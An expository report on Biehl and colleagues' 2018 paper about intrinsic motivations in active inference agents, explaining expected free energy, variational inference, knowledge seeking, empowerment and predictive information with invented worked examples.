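# Biehl and colleagues (2018) on intrinsic motivations in active inference agents

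## What the paper asked and what it builds on

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent updates its beliefs and selects its actions by minimising one quantity. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it to explain how brains work, but engineers can also use it to build artificial agents. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) asked how much of the theory can change while the rest still works. They found that other objectives that need no external reward can replace expected free energy, the score that standard active inference gives to planned actions. They also found that a designer can usually change how the agent forms beliefs without changing how it picks actions, and vice versa.

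The question mattered because Friston's group presents active inference as a corollary of the free energy principle rather than one design among many. On their account, a self-organising system must minimise variational free energy, a measure of how badly its beliefs fit its model and its data, or its states will disperse. In its papers, the group describes expected free energy as having the same form as variational free energy, or even as following from it. Biehl and colleagues took this to suggest that no other objective would be compatible with the theory. If so, a researcher who wanted a robot to seek knowledge or control for its own sake would have to use a different framework.

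Biehl and colleagues wrote out the formal definitions and checked that other objectives fit the active inference framework. They ran no simulations, so their work doesn't show how such agents would behave or whether any brain works this way.

### Two traditions

Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, set out the version of the theory that the 2018 paper separates into its parts. Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference*, applied the scheme to eye movements and restated it in words. The agent has a generative model, an internal probability model of how hidden states of the world produce what it senses. It infers those states from its observations. Because its observations depend on its actions, it keeps separate expectations for each policy, meaning each sequence of actions it might take. Policies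 with lower expected free energy are more probable.

That score combines epistemic value and extrinsic value. Epistemic value is how much the agent expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states. Extrinsic value is how well those observations match the preferences the agent starts with. Friston and colleagues argue that combining the two resolves the old conflict between exploring and exploiting, because the agent gathers information until there is none left to gain and then acts according to its preferences.

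*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or right arm, and a cue at a separate location shows which. An agent that enters an arm has to stay there. At the start it gives each arm a probability of one half, and after reading the cue it is certain. Going to the cue earns no reward, so an agent that looked only one step ahead at its preferences would have no reason to go there, but epistemic value gives an agent that reason.

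Biehl and colleagues count the preferences as external value and mostly set them aside. Their comparison concerns the part of the score that remains when the agent has been given no preferences. This part connects active inference to the second tradition, research on intrinsic motivation.

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci used the term "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is satisfying in itself, rather than for what it leads to. Researchers in robotics and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems) turned the idea into formulas for objectives that an agent can compute from its own interaction with the world, with no external reward. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and they reach that view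 without estimating the effect on their survival. Salge and colleagues suppose that some simpler internal motivation stands in for that calculation, much as pain makes an animal move away from fire without any thought of death.

Biehl and colleagues also trace the history of intrinsic motivations. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, from 1991, steers an agent away from surroundings that are either fully predictable or hopelessly random. Later proposals rewarded an agent for improving its predictions, or for keeping its learning difficult but manageable. Another approach, homeokinesis, favoured behaviour that the agent's own model predicts well, but such an agent tends to settle into a stable, monotonous state. Nihat Ay and colleagues reformulated the idea in information theory as predictive information, the amount of information the past contains about the future. A monotonous past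 contains little information, so high predictive information requires variety as well as predictability.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general substitute for utility functions that designers have to invent and adjust for each case. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor values, which roughly measures how much the agent could affect the world in ways it can sense. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment does not drive an agent to explore. Unlike a curious agent, an agent with high empowerment in a place it hardly knows has no reason to look around. Biehl and colleagues consider empowerment and predictive information, and add the knowledge-seeking agent, whose only objective is to learn which environment it is in.

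Several of the authors had worked on empowerment before they turned to active inference. Daniel Polani, of the University of Hertfordshire, had helped to introduce empowerment. Christoph Salge, of Hertfordshire and New York University's Game Innovation Lab, had written the survey with the corkscrew. He and Christian Guckelsberger, of the Computational Creativity Group at Goldsmiths in London, had used empowerment to control video game characters. Simón Smith worked at Hertfordshire and the University of Edinburgh. Martin Biehl, of the Tokyo company Araya, contributed the initial formal analysis.

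Biehl and colleagues published the work on 30 August 2018 as a methods article in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*, in a collection on consciousness in humanoid robots. Friston was one of the two reviewers, so the person best placed to spot a misreading of the 2015 scheme had the chance to object, though reviewing the paper does not commit him to its conclusions.

### Three steps against four entangled elements

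Most designs for an agent that perceives and acts separate three steps. The agent learns the consequences of its actions, evaluates those consequences with an objective function, and chooses an action based on that evaluation. An engineer can therefore change the behaviour by rewriting the objective, without changing how the agent learns.

Active inference, Biehl and colleagues argue, entangles four elements:

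- **Inference**: the agent revises its beliefs in response to what it has sensed and done.
- **Approximation**: exact revision by Bayes' rule soon costs too much, so the agent looks for the closest match within a simpler family of probability distributions. This is variational inference.
- **Action selection**: the agent arrives at a probability distribution over actions and samples from it.
- **Objective**: expected free energy makes some action sequences more probable than others.

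Active inference uses a single minimisation to produce both the agent's beliefs and its probabilities for action, and the agent's objective is part of the expression being minimised. This makes the theory attractive as a unified account of the mind, but it also makes it hard to tell which parts depend on which.

Biehl and colleagues rebuilt the scheme from separate parts. They began with exact Bayesian inference, introduced the approximation, added action selection for an arbitrary objective, and then combined everything into a single optimisation. They also asked whether active inference approximates some exact Bayesian calculation, as ordinary variational inference does. They came close, but could not find or construct a model that leads directly to the 2015 scheme.

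### Once round the perception-action loop

To compare objectives from different fields, Biehl and colleagues needed a common description of an agent in a world. They used the perception-action loop, which treats time as a series of steps and links four variables: the environment state *e*, the sensor value *s*, the memory state *m* and the action *a*.

For example, a robot in the T-maze starts at the centre at time 0, with the reward on the left. This environment state, e₀, produces a sensor value s₀, which shows the centre of the maze but nothing about the reward. The robot stores s₀, and its memory is now m₁. Based on m₁, it performs action a₁, a move to the cue. Together, a₁ and e₀ produce a new state e₁, with the robot at the cue and the reward still on the left. In turn, e₁ produces s₁, a cue that points left. The robot adds s₁ and a₁ to its memory, which becomes m₂, and the cycle repeats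 until a final time step.

Each link is a probability, so any of them may be noisy. Let p(x|y) stand for the probability of x given y. The environment contributes p(eₜ|aₜ,eₜ₋₁), which describes how states change, and p(sₜ|eₜ), which describes how states produce sensor values. The agent contributes p(mₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ,mₜ), which describes how memory grows, and p(aₜ|mₜ), which describes how memory leads to action. Biehl and colleagues count even a robot's wheels and their slippage as part of the environment, because the robot has access to the command it sent but not to exactly how the wheels turned. They also count the physical workings of the sensors as environment.

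Biehl and colleagues make the strong assumption that the agent remembers every past sensor value and action. The memory includes actions because the agent may choose them at random, in which case its earlier memory would not determine what it did. Storage is a smaller problem than computation. At time 20 the memory holds 39 entries, while exact inference over just two possible environment states already involves a sum over 2²⁰ histories, about a million. The main inefficiency is that the agent stores only raw data and none of its conclusions, so it has to work everything out again at each step. But the assumption keeps the model simple. With the environment and memory fixed, only the choice of action, p(aₜ|mₜ), remains to be specified, and every objective in the paper is a different way of specifying it.

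So far all the probabilities describe what really happens. Friston calls the environment's part in this the generative process, and the agent generally has no access to it. The agent instead has a generative model, which Biehl and colleagues write as q, using p for the true dynamics. The model must have the same possible sensor values and actions as the true dynamics, or the agent could not feed its experience into it. The environment states need not match, and van Oostrum and colleagues note that the model usually has far fewer of them than the world does. The model also does not describe how the agent makes decisions. Instead, the agent supposes various future actions and uses the model to predict what would follow from each.

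For simplicity, Friston and colleagues (2015) gave the agent the true dynamics, so it could be uncertain about the state of the world but not about how the world worked. Following Friston's later work, Biehl and colleagues add unknown parameters, written Θ, for the rules by which states change and produce sensor values, which gives a knowledge-seeking agent rules to learn. The agent uses the model and its memory to derive the complete posterior, which is its beliefs about everything it has not observed under each possible plan. All the objectives in the paper are functions of those beliefs.

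### Three measures of uncertainty

The objectives are built from three quantities of information theory. With logarithms to base 2, the unit of each is the bit.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a variable X, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

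**Mutual information** measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X: I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). If a witness reports the result of a hidden fair coin toss and is right nine times in ten, the report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits about the toss. It would carry the full bit if the witness were always right, and nothing if the witness were guessing.

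Mutual information is symmetric, which matters when an agent wants to learn about something it cannot see. Suppose a box holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and one is drawn at random. The next toss comes up heads with probability 0.75, which gives it an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the coin's identity were known, the average uncertainty about the toss would be 0.5 bits (1 for the fair coin, 0 for the other). Knowing the coin therefore provides 0.31 bits of information about the toss, and by symmetry, seeing the toss provides the same amount, on average, about the coin. The other 0.5 bits of the toss's entropy are randomness that reveals nothing about the coin.

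**Relative entropy**, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes: KL[r||q] = Σ r(x) log₂(r(x)/q(x)). If r is the real behaviour of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and q is the belief of an observer who thinks it is fair, the relative entropy is 0.53 bits per toss. This is the difference between the observer's average surprise, 1 bit per toss, and the 0.47 bits that someone who knew the bias would average.

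Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions agree. Unlike mutual information, it depends on the order of the distributions. If the coin is really fair and the observer believes in the nine-in-ten bias, the figure rises to 0.74 bits. If the observer is certain that a fair coin has two heads, it is infinite, because the observer has ruled out tails. In variational inference, r is the approximate beliefs and q the exact ones, so an approximation is penalised much more for giving weight to what the exact beliefs exclude than for overlooking an unlikely possibility. Variational methods do tend to be overconfident in the second way.

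## How the agent forms beliefs and chooses actions

The objectives in the 2018 paper all score the complete posterior, which the agent derives from its generative model. Biehl and colleagues took the model from Friston's group with small changes. It gives a probability to every possible run of states, sensor values and actions:

q(s,e,a,θ) = q(θ) q(e₀|θ) q(s₀|e₀,θ) × ∏ₜ q(aₜ) q(eₜ|aₜ,eₜ₋₁,θ) q(sₜ|eₜ,θ)

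Here θ stands for the unknown rules of the world, including how likely each starting state is. The prior q(θ) is the agent's belief about those rules before it has any experience. Nothing else in the model influences the actions, so the agent can learn about the world from experience but not about what it will do next.

To assess a plan, the agent fixes the past at its remembered values, sets the future actions to the planned ones and applies Bayes' rule. The result is the complete posterior for that plan, a joint distribution over future sensor values, all past and future states, and the rules. If m is the agent's memory, and the signs ₋ and ₊ mark past and future, the complete posterior splits into two factors:

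q(s₊,e₋,e₊,θ|a₊,m) = q(s₊,e₊|a₊,eₜ₋₁,θ) × q(e₋,θ|m)

The predictive factor, q(s₊,e₊|a₊,eₜ₋₁,θ), gives the consequences of a plan for an agent that already knows the latest state and the rules. It comes from the model, and experience never changes it. The posterior factor, q(e₋,θ|m), contains the agent's beliefs, based on past experience, about which states have occurred and which rules hold. The agent must update this factor after every step.

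Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a sign points to one of them. The agent thinks the sign is equally likely to be accurate or to point at random. If the sign points left, the posterior factor, calculated with Bayes' rule, gives a probability of 0.75 that the prize is behind the left door. The predictive factor specifies that opening the correct door reveals the prize. Combining the two factors gives the plan "open left" a 0.75 chance of success.

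### Approximating the past

This calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of states and steps grows. Bayes' rule requires the total probability of everything the agent has sensed, which means adding up the probabilities for every sequence of hidden states that could have produced it. With |E| possible states and t steps, there are |E|ᵗ sequences. Ten states and 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences, which would take a computer more than 3,000 years at a billion sequences per second.

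Much of the difficulty comes from the agent not knowing the rules, θ. An agent that knew θ could carry forward its belief about the current state and revise it one step at a time. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that belief propagation, an algorithm that works this way, gives exact probabilities in tree-like models, which they say include the usual active inference models. But if the agent has to learn θ, every step is evidence about the rules, and the rules affect every other step, so the sum no longer splits into smaller sums.

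Variational inference replaces the sum with a search through a simpler family of distributions r(e₋,θ|φ), where φ is a set of adjustable numbers. The agent looks for the φ that brings r closest to the exact posterior factor. Biehl and colleagues use the "mean-field" family, which treats each past state and each part of θ as independent of all the others. With ten possible states and 20 steps, the agent can then describe the past states with 20 tables of ten probabilities instead of one table with 10²⁰ entries.

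The agent cannot measure its distance from the exact answer directly, because it does not have the exact answer. It minimises variational free energy instead:

F[φ] = KL[r(e₋,θ|φ) || q(e₋,θ|m)] − log q(s₋|a₋)

The last term does not depend on φ, so any φ that lowers F also lowers the divergence. The agent can compute F as a whole from the generative model, whose factors it knows, without going through every history. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that F is called a free energy because it can also be written as an expected energy minus an entropy, but distinguishes F from the free energy of statistical mechanics.

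The mean-field approximation can make beliefs badly overconfident, as the example of the two doors shows. The table compares the exact beliefs after the sign has pointed left with their closest mean-field approximation.

| Prize | Sign | Exact probability | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Accurate | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Left | Random | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Right | Accurate | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Random | 0.25 | 0 |

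If a sign pointing left is accurate, the prize cannot be behind the right-hand door. The approximation must also give zero probability to an accurate sign combined with a prize on the right, or the divergence would be infinite. But because it treats the prize's location and the sign's accuracy as independent, it can do so only by ruling out the right-hand door or ruling out an accurate sign. Ruling out the door fits better, so the agent becomes certain that the prize is on the left, although the probability is only 0.75. It would then see no point in looking for a second clue. Most cases are milder, because most models do not rule anything out completely, but Biehl and colleagues warn that ignoring unlikely possibilities can lead to poor decisions. Gottwald and Braun found that mean-field agents may fail to head for a goal even in a simple grid world, where each position depends on the one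 before.

Variational inference also removes only some of the computation. In a widely used algorithm, the computation in each round of optimisation grows with the square of the time elapsed, and experiments suggest that the number of rounds grows too. Biehl and colleagues suggest that the agent could forget some of its past to reduce this computation. They do not approximate the predictive factor, so the computation needed to look ahead still grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and the agent can consider only short plans.

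### The universal agent as a special case

Universal reinforcement learning studies idealised agents that assume as little as possible about their environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe the Bayesian version. The agent keeps a list of candidate environments ν, each with a weight w_ν, and predicts its next sensor value s with the weighted average of their predictions, ξ(s) = Σ w_ν ν(s). When the value arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(s)/ξ(s), which shifts weight towards the environments that gave that value a higher probability than the average.

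Biehl and colleagues showed that this agent's predictions and belief updates are a special case of their scheme. They set the environment state equal to the whole history of sensor values and actions. The next state adds one action and one sensor value to this history, and since the agent knows its own action, it only has to predict the sensor value. Each value of θ then describes a complete environment, and the agent's belief in θ serves as the weight w_ν.

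The two-door room has four candidate environments, one for each combination of prize and sign, and each starts with a weight of 0.25. The probability that the sign points left is 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in these environments, which averages to 0.5. If the agent sees the sign point left, it multiplies each weight by that environment's probability and divides by 0.5. The new weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which match the exact column of the table.

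The match holds only if both agents consider the same class of environments, and Biehl and colleagues prove it for finite time and finitely many states. AIXI, the best-known universal agent, considers a vastly larger class, including every computable environment. It gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe, and no computer can run it exactly.

The agents also plan differently. Biehl and colleagues follow the active inference literature in scoring fixed sequences of actions, while a universal agent scores policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose the agent knows that the sign is accurate but has not read it yet, and cares only about the prize. A fixed sequence has to specify the left or right door in advance, so it succeeds half the time whether or not it includes reading the sign. An agent that compares fixed sequences therefore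 has no reason to read it. The policy "read the sign, then open the door it points to" always succeeds. Both agents would open the correct door once they had read the sign, because both plan again after each step, but only the universal agent takes this into account when deciding whether to read it.

This problem can go unnoticed when the objective rewards information directly. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, compared several planners over 200 episodes in each of two mazes. In a T-maze where every move worked as intended, standard expected free energy planning, which scores fixed sequences, always read the cue and found the reward. In the other maze, moves could fail, a cue showed the correct goal, and a safe option gave a smaller reward. There the standard planner read the cue in 66% of episodes and reached the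 goal in 61%. Their proposed method, in which actions depend on the state reached, succeeded every time.

### From values to actions

Biehl and colleagues define an intrinsic motivation as a function that takes the complete posteriors and a plan and returns a number, the plan's value Q(a₊,m). The agent could simply choose the plan with the highest value. Active inference uses the softmax rule instead:

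probability of a₊ = exp(γQ(a₊,m)) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two plans have values 1 and 0, the better one gets probability 0.73 at γ = 1 and 0.993 at γ = 5. At γ = 0 the agent picks either plan with equal probability, and as γ grows without limit, the probability of the better plan approaches 1. The agent performs only the first action of the plan it draws, then starts again with one more sensor value in memory.

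The action probabilities depend only on the product of γ and Q, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling γ. Anyone who compares two objectives at the same γ should therefore check that their values are on similar scales. Otherwise, one agent may look more decisive only because its values are larger.

Reinforcement learning often uses softmax to make an agent explore. Biehl and colleagues doubt that an agent with an intrinsic motivation needs this, since many such motivations already drive exploration. They also mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one state and one set of rules from its beliefs and plans as if they were true. Because the agent then plans as if it has nothing left to learn about the rules, this method cannot work with an objective that rewards such learning.

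### One optimisation for beliefs and actions

So far the agent has formed its beliefs first and then chosen an action. Active inference does both in one minimisation. Biehl and colleagues rebuilt active inference in stages.

They began by changing the generative model, because its actions do not depend on the past. They wrote the softmax rule into it as a prior over the agent's own future actions, q(a₊|m). The resulting model is awkward. A full round of exact Bayesian inference takes place inside one of its links, and its structure changes at every time step. It is logically sound, though, and ordinary variational inference applies to it. With r(a₊|π) as the approximate distribution over plans, where π is a second set of adjustable numbers, the free energy is:

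F[φ,π] = F[φ] + KL[r(a₊|π) || q(a₊|m)]

The belief term contains only φ, and the action term contains only π. The minimisation therefore splits into two independent problems, and the beliefs the agent learns by adjusting φ do not affect its actions. Since only actions matter here, Biehl and colleagues call the result of the belief problem "mere ornament".

Written out, the action term is:

KL[r(a₊|π) || q(a₊|m)] = −H(r) − γ Σ r(a₊|π) Q(a₊,m) + log Z

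The expansion published by Biehl and colleagues omits the γ that the softmax rule requires. The formula rewards both high expected value and variety in the choice of plans. For plans worth 1 and 0 at γ = 1, always choosing the better plan gives a divergence of 0.31 (in natural logarithms), and choosing by coin toss gives 0.12. Choosing the better plan with probability 0.73 reduces the divergence to zero.

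The values in this formula still come from exact inference, which the agent cannot afford. Active inference replaces them with values computed from the approximate beliefs, Q(a₊,φ), so that the prior over actions becomes q(a₊|φ). The agent then minimises:

F[φ] + KL[r(a₊|π) || q(a₊|φ)]

The two problems can no longer be solved separately, because φ appears in both terms. This is the basis for the claim that active inference produces beliefs and actions from a single optimisation. But when the sum is written as one fraction inside a logarithm, φ appears in the numerator as part of the approximation and in the denominator as part of the model the agent is approximating. Variational inference needs a fixed target, and this one changes whenever the agent adjusts its beliefs, so the expression is not a true variational free energy.

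Gottwald and Braun raise the same objection. They add that active inference researchers largely ignore the extra dependence in practice. Those researchers' algorithms improve the beliefs for each plan and then the probabilities of the plans, so perception and action minimise two different free energies. In Gottwald and Braun's grid-world simulations, agents that accounted for the dependence could behave very differently from agents that ignored it.

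In the simplified version above, if r(a₊|π) can take any shape, it can match the prior over actions exactly, even though that prior changes with φ. The action term then falls to zero, and the agent ends up with the same beliefs and actions that two separate steps would have produced. In the full scheme of Friston and colleagues, the agent also infers γ and treats it as independent of its actions. The two distributions then cannot match in general, and the agent can lower the total by shifting its beliefs away from the best approximation of the past.

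A few months later, Biehl's *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (2018) gave a shorter account based on distances between points in two spaces. One space contains all possible sets of beliefs about the consequences of actions, and the other contains all probability distributions over plans. The softmax rule maps each point in the first space to a point in the second, which Biehl calls the induced policy. The agent searches for approximate beliefs close to the exact ones and, at the same time, for a separate distribution over plans close to the policy that its approximate beliefs induce. Active inference minimises the sum of these two distances, measured as divergences. Biehl shows that relabelling the distributions turns this sum into Friston's formula. The motivation enters only through the softmax map, so a designer can replace the motivation without changing anything else.

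### Does expected free energy follow from the principle?

Without a generative model that leads directly to the 2015 scheme, the case that an agent must use expected free energy rests on a more general reductio ad absurdum from Friston's group. The group argues that agents must minimise their free energy, so they can act only in ways that minimise it in the future, and that since the future is uncertain, they must minimise the free energy they expect.

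Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reject the last step. Variational free energy includes a complexity penalty, which grows as the agent's beliefs after an observation move away from its beliefs before it. Extending free energy to future observations turns this into a penalty on expected learning. Millidge and colleagues call the resulting quantity the free energy of the future and show that it discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain about hidden states. For an agent that has not yet read an accurate sign in the two-door room, that gain is 1 bit. So extending free energy into the future does not by itself produce the curiosity that made expected free energy attractive.

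Millidge and colleagues want to keep curiosity, and the objective they propose, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, also rewards information. But their result undercuts the reductio, which relies on treating the two free energies as the same. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) concludes from this that nobody can claim an agent that minimises expected free energy also minimises its variational free energy unless someone establishes the link. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also treats them as distinct quantities with different uses.

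An agent can choose actions using a sound variational model if the designer drops expected free energy. Gottwald and Braun describe a version of active inference that multiplies the agent's preferences directly into its generative model. The target then stays fixed, and the method becomes a case of control as inference, an established approach in machine learning. However, the resulting agent lacks curiosity. When Nuijten and colleagues tested an objective of this kind in the T-maze, the agent never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% of episodes.

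Nuijten and colleagues offer the most direct answer to the defenders' problem. They still minimise ordinary variational free energy, but add three "epistemic priors" to the model. These favour plans that leave many future states open, states in which sensor values are predictable, and observations from which the agent would learn about the rules. The free energy then equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity penalty and a constant. With the priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in every T-maze episode. In a larger grid world, where it had to find a key and unlock a door, the agent with the priors succeeded 89% of the time, the same rate as a planner that used a different correction.

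Nuijten and colleagues show that expected free energy planning can be written as variational inference, but not that the free energy principle requires it. They acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy. The priors also depend on the approximate beliefs that the agent is still optimising, much as the action prior did in the 2015 scheme, so the agent has to find beliefs that are optimal under priors that those same beliefs define. Gradient-based optimisation converged reliably in all three test environments, but the priors still change as the beliefs do. Nuijten and colleagues trace this to epistemic value itself, which depends on how observations would change the agent's beliefs.

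## The four motivations, defined and compared

Biehl and colleagues compare four ways to value a plan: expected free energy without its preferences, knowledge seeking, empowerment and predictive information. All four take the complete posterior as input, so a designer can swap one for another without changing the rest of the agent.

Biehl and colleagues treat dependence on the complete posterior as necessary for an intrinsic motivation, but not sufficient. They exclude objectives that depend directly on memory, such as one that rewards sensor values the agent has never had before. Their reason is that they take intrinsic motivation to concern the agent's model of the world rather than the particular data behind it, a position they compare to Schmidhuber's.

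### The formulas

In the formulas below, S is the sensor values during a plan *a*, E is the environment states over the same steps, and Θ is the unknown rules. The agent calculates every quantity from its own beliefs, so errors in its model make the values wrong.

Expected free energy without preferences, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is:

−H(S|E) + I(S:Θ|a)

H(S|E) is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about sensor values that would remain if the agent knew the environment states. It lowers the score of plans that lead to places where the sensors are unreliable. I(S:Θ|a) is the information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn about the rules from the sensor values. Friston and colleagues' 2015 scheme had no such term. Friston's group later added one for the rules that govern the sensors, and Biehl and colleagues extended it to all the rules.

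A knowledge-seeking agent uses the information gain alone:

I(S:Θ|a)

Knowledge seeking is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs about the rules after it receives new sensor values and its beliefs before. It is one of the two terms of expected free energy, so knowledge seeking and expected free energy differ only in how they treat ambiguity.

Empowerment divides the future into actions that the agent is evaluating, *a*, and later actions that it might take afterwards:

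max I(A_later : S_final | a), over all probability distributions for A_later

Empowerment is the amount of information an agent could send to its own sensors through its later actions if it chose them with the best possible probabilities. This amount is the value of the earlier actions, which bring the agent to the place where it would have that influence. The later actions are used only to work out what is possible, and *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) emphasises that the agent never carries out these sequences.

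Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* illustrates empowerment with an agent on an infinite grid that can stay put or move one cell at a time. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so if it senses its position, its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can see and push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent cannot see the box, its empowerment is still 5.93 bits.

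Predictive information splits the sensor values of the planned period into two halves:

I(S_earlier : S_later | a)

The value is how much information the first half of the agent's future sensor readings gives about the second half. Past readings don't count because no plan can change them.

The four formulas use different parts of the complete posterior. Empowerment and predictive information need only the agent's predictions of sensor values. Knowledge seeking also needs beliefs about the rules, and expected free energy needs beliefs about hidden states as well.

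### Four rooms

Biehl and colleagues give no numerical example, so the one below was invented for this report. An agent enters one of four rooms and gets a sensor reading of 0 or 1. It then presses one of two buttons and gets a second reading.

- **Quiet room**: both readings are always 0.
- **Noise room**: the sensor produces each reading by a fair coin toss.
- **Fixed-light room**: a light is either always on or always off. An unknown rule of the environment determines which, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. The sensor reports the light accurately, and the buttons do nothing.
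- **Switch room**: the light is off when the agent enters. One button turns it on and the other leaves it off, and the agent knows which is which.

The table gives the values in bits. Empowerment evaluates the choice of room and treats the button as the later action, while the other three evaluate the room and the button together.

| Room | Expected free energy score | Knowledge seeking | Predictive information | Empowerment |
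|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the noise room, each reading has 1 bit of uncertainty even for an agent that knows everything about the room, so the ambiguity penalty is 2 bits. The other three values are zero because the agent cannot learn a rule from the readings, use one reading to predict another, or influence the readings with the buttons.

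In the fixed-light room, the first reading shows which rule holds, so the information gain is 1 bit. The agent can then predict the second reading perfectly, so the predictive information is also 1 bit. In the switch room, the agent already knows what each plan will produce, so there is nothing to learn and no variety to predict. But it can choose between two distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

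The ranking changes after one visit to the fixed-light room. The agent then knows whether the light is on, and all the values for that room fall to 0. The switch room keeps its 1 bit of empowerment no matter how often the agent returns.

With γ = 1 in the softmax rule, an agent that uses expected free energy first enters the fixed-light room with probability 0.56 and the noise room with probability 0.03. A knowledge seeker enters them with probabilities 0.48 and 0.17. Once both agents have learned about the light, the knowledge seeker picks each room with probability 0.25, while the other agent still enters the noise room with a probability of only 0.04.

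Knowledge seeking and predictive information agree in all four rooms, but they can differ. Suppose a coin toss resets the light before each visit, and the agent knows this. The agent then has no rule to learn, so a knowledge seeker gains nothing from the room. The first reading still predicts the second, so predictive information is 1 bit on every visit.

Empowerment depends on what the agent knows about its own influence. If the agent does not know which of the two buttons turns on the light, it averages over the two possible wirings and predicts even odds for the light whichever button it presses. Its calculated empowerment is therefore 0, although its real influence is 1 bit. A knowledge seeker would value pressing a button at 1 bit. After one press the agent knows the wiring, so its empowerment rises to 1 bit and the knowledge seeker's value for another press falls to 0. This illustrates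 Salge and colleagues' point that empowerment does not drive exploration.

Empowerment can also understate control when the agent knows the rules but the world is noisy. Biehl and colleagues use an "open-loop" formula, in which each probing sequence is fixed in advance. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that an agent that can correct its course after a disturbance may have more control than this formula measures. In their alternative, process empowerment, the probing actions can depend on what has happened so far. The two measures are equal when the world is deterministic. They also don't differ in the four rooms, where the agent presses only one button.

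The ambiguity term depends on how the model separates the world from the sensors. If the coin tosses in the noise room came from a flickering light that the sensor reported accurately, the agent would get the same readings, but ambiguity would be 0 and the room's score would rise from −2 to 0. Similarly, if the unknown rule in the fixed-light room were about whether the sensor always reported 0 or always reported 1 for the same light, the agent would count 1 bit of ambiguity, because it averages over unknown rules when it calculates H(S|E). This would cancel the 1 bit of information gain. Two agents with identical predictions about their readings can therefore prefer different rooms.

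Another difference arises because, as Biehl and colleagues note, the active inference literature usually calculates the score for each time step separately and adds the results. In the fixed-light room, each of the two readings taken alone carries 1 bit about the rule, so this shortcut gives 2 bits, although the agent can learn only 1.

### Two ways to remove the preferences

Calling −H(S|E) the intrinsic part of expected free energy assumes a particular way of removing the agent's preferences. Leaving aside the information gain about rules, the full score is:

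−H(S|E) − KL[d(S|a) || p]

Here d(S|a) is the agent's prediction of its sensor values under plan *a*, and p is the distribution of sensor values that it prefers. The divergence between them is known as risk. By definition, −KL[d(S|a) || p] equals H(S|a) + E[log p], where E[log p] is the average log preference under the plan. Substituting this gives H(S|a) − H(S|E) + E[log p], and the first two terms are the mutual information between sensor values and states:

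−H(S|E) − KL[d(S|a) || p] = I(S:E|a) + E[log p]

van Oostrum and colleagues prove the same equality, with ambiguity and risk on one side and information gain and utility on the other. The two sides are equal as wholes, but their parts do not match.

Biehl and colleagues delete the divergence on the left, which leaves only −H(S|E), an aversion to ambiguity. This is equivalent to making the preferences match the agent's predictions for each plan, so no plan carries any risk.

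The alternative is to give the agent equal preferences for all sensor values. With |S| possible values, E[log p] is −log |S| for every plan. The score becomes I(S:E|a) − log |S|, so the agent chooses the plan that it expects to provide the most information about the hidden state.

The table applies both methods to the reading after the button press. There are two possible readings, so the constant is 1 bit.

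| Room | H(S\|a) | H(S\|E) | Preferences deleted | Preferences flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fixed light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The left side of the identity gives the same values for flat preferences. In the quiet room, for example, ambiguity is 0 and the divergence between a fully predictable reading and a flat preference is 1 bit, so the score is −1.

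With the preferences deleted, the agent avoids the noise room and is indifferent among the other three. With flat preferences, it seeks the fixed-light room and is indifferent among the others, including the noise room. Flat preferences therefore keep an agent's curiosity about hidden states, while deletion removes it. Friston and colleagues call this curiosity epistemic value, and it draws an agent to the cue in a T-maze.

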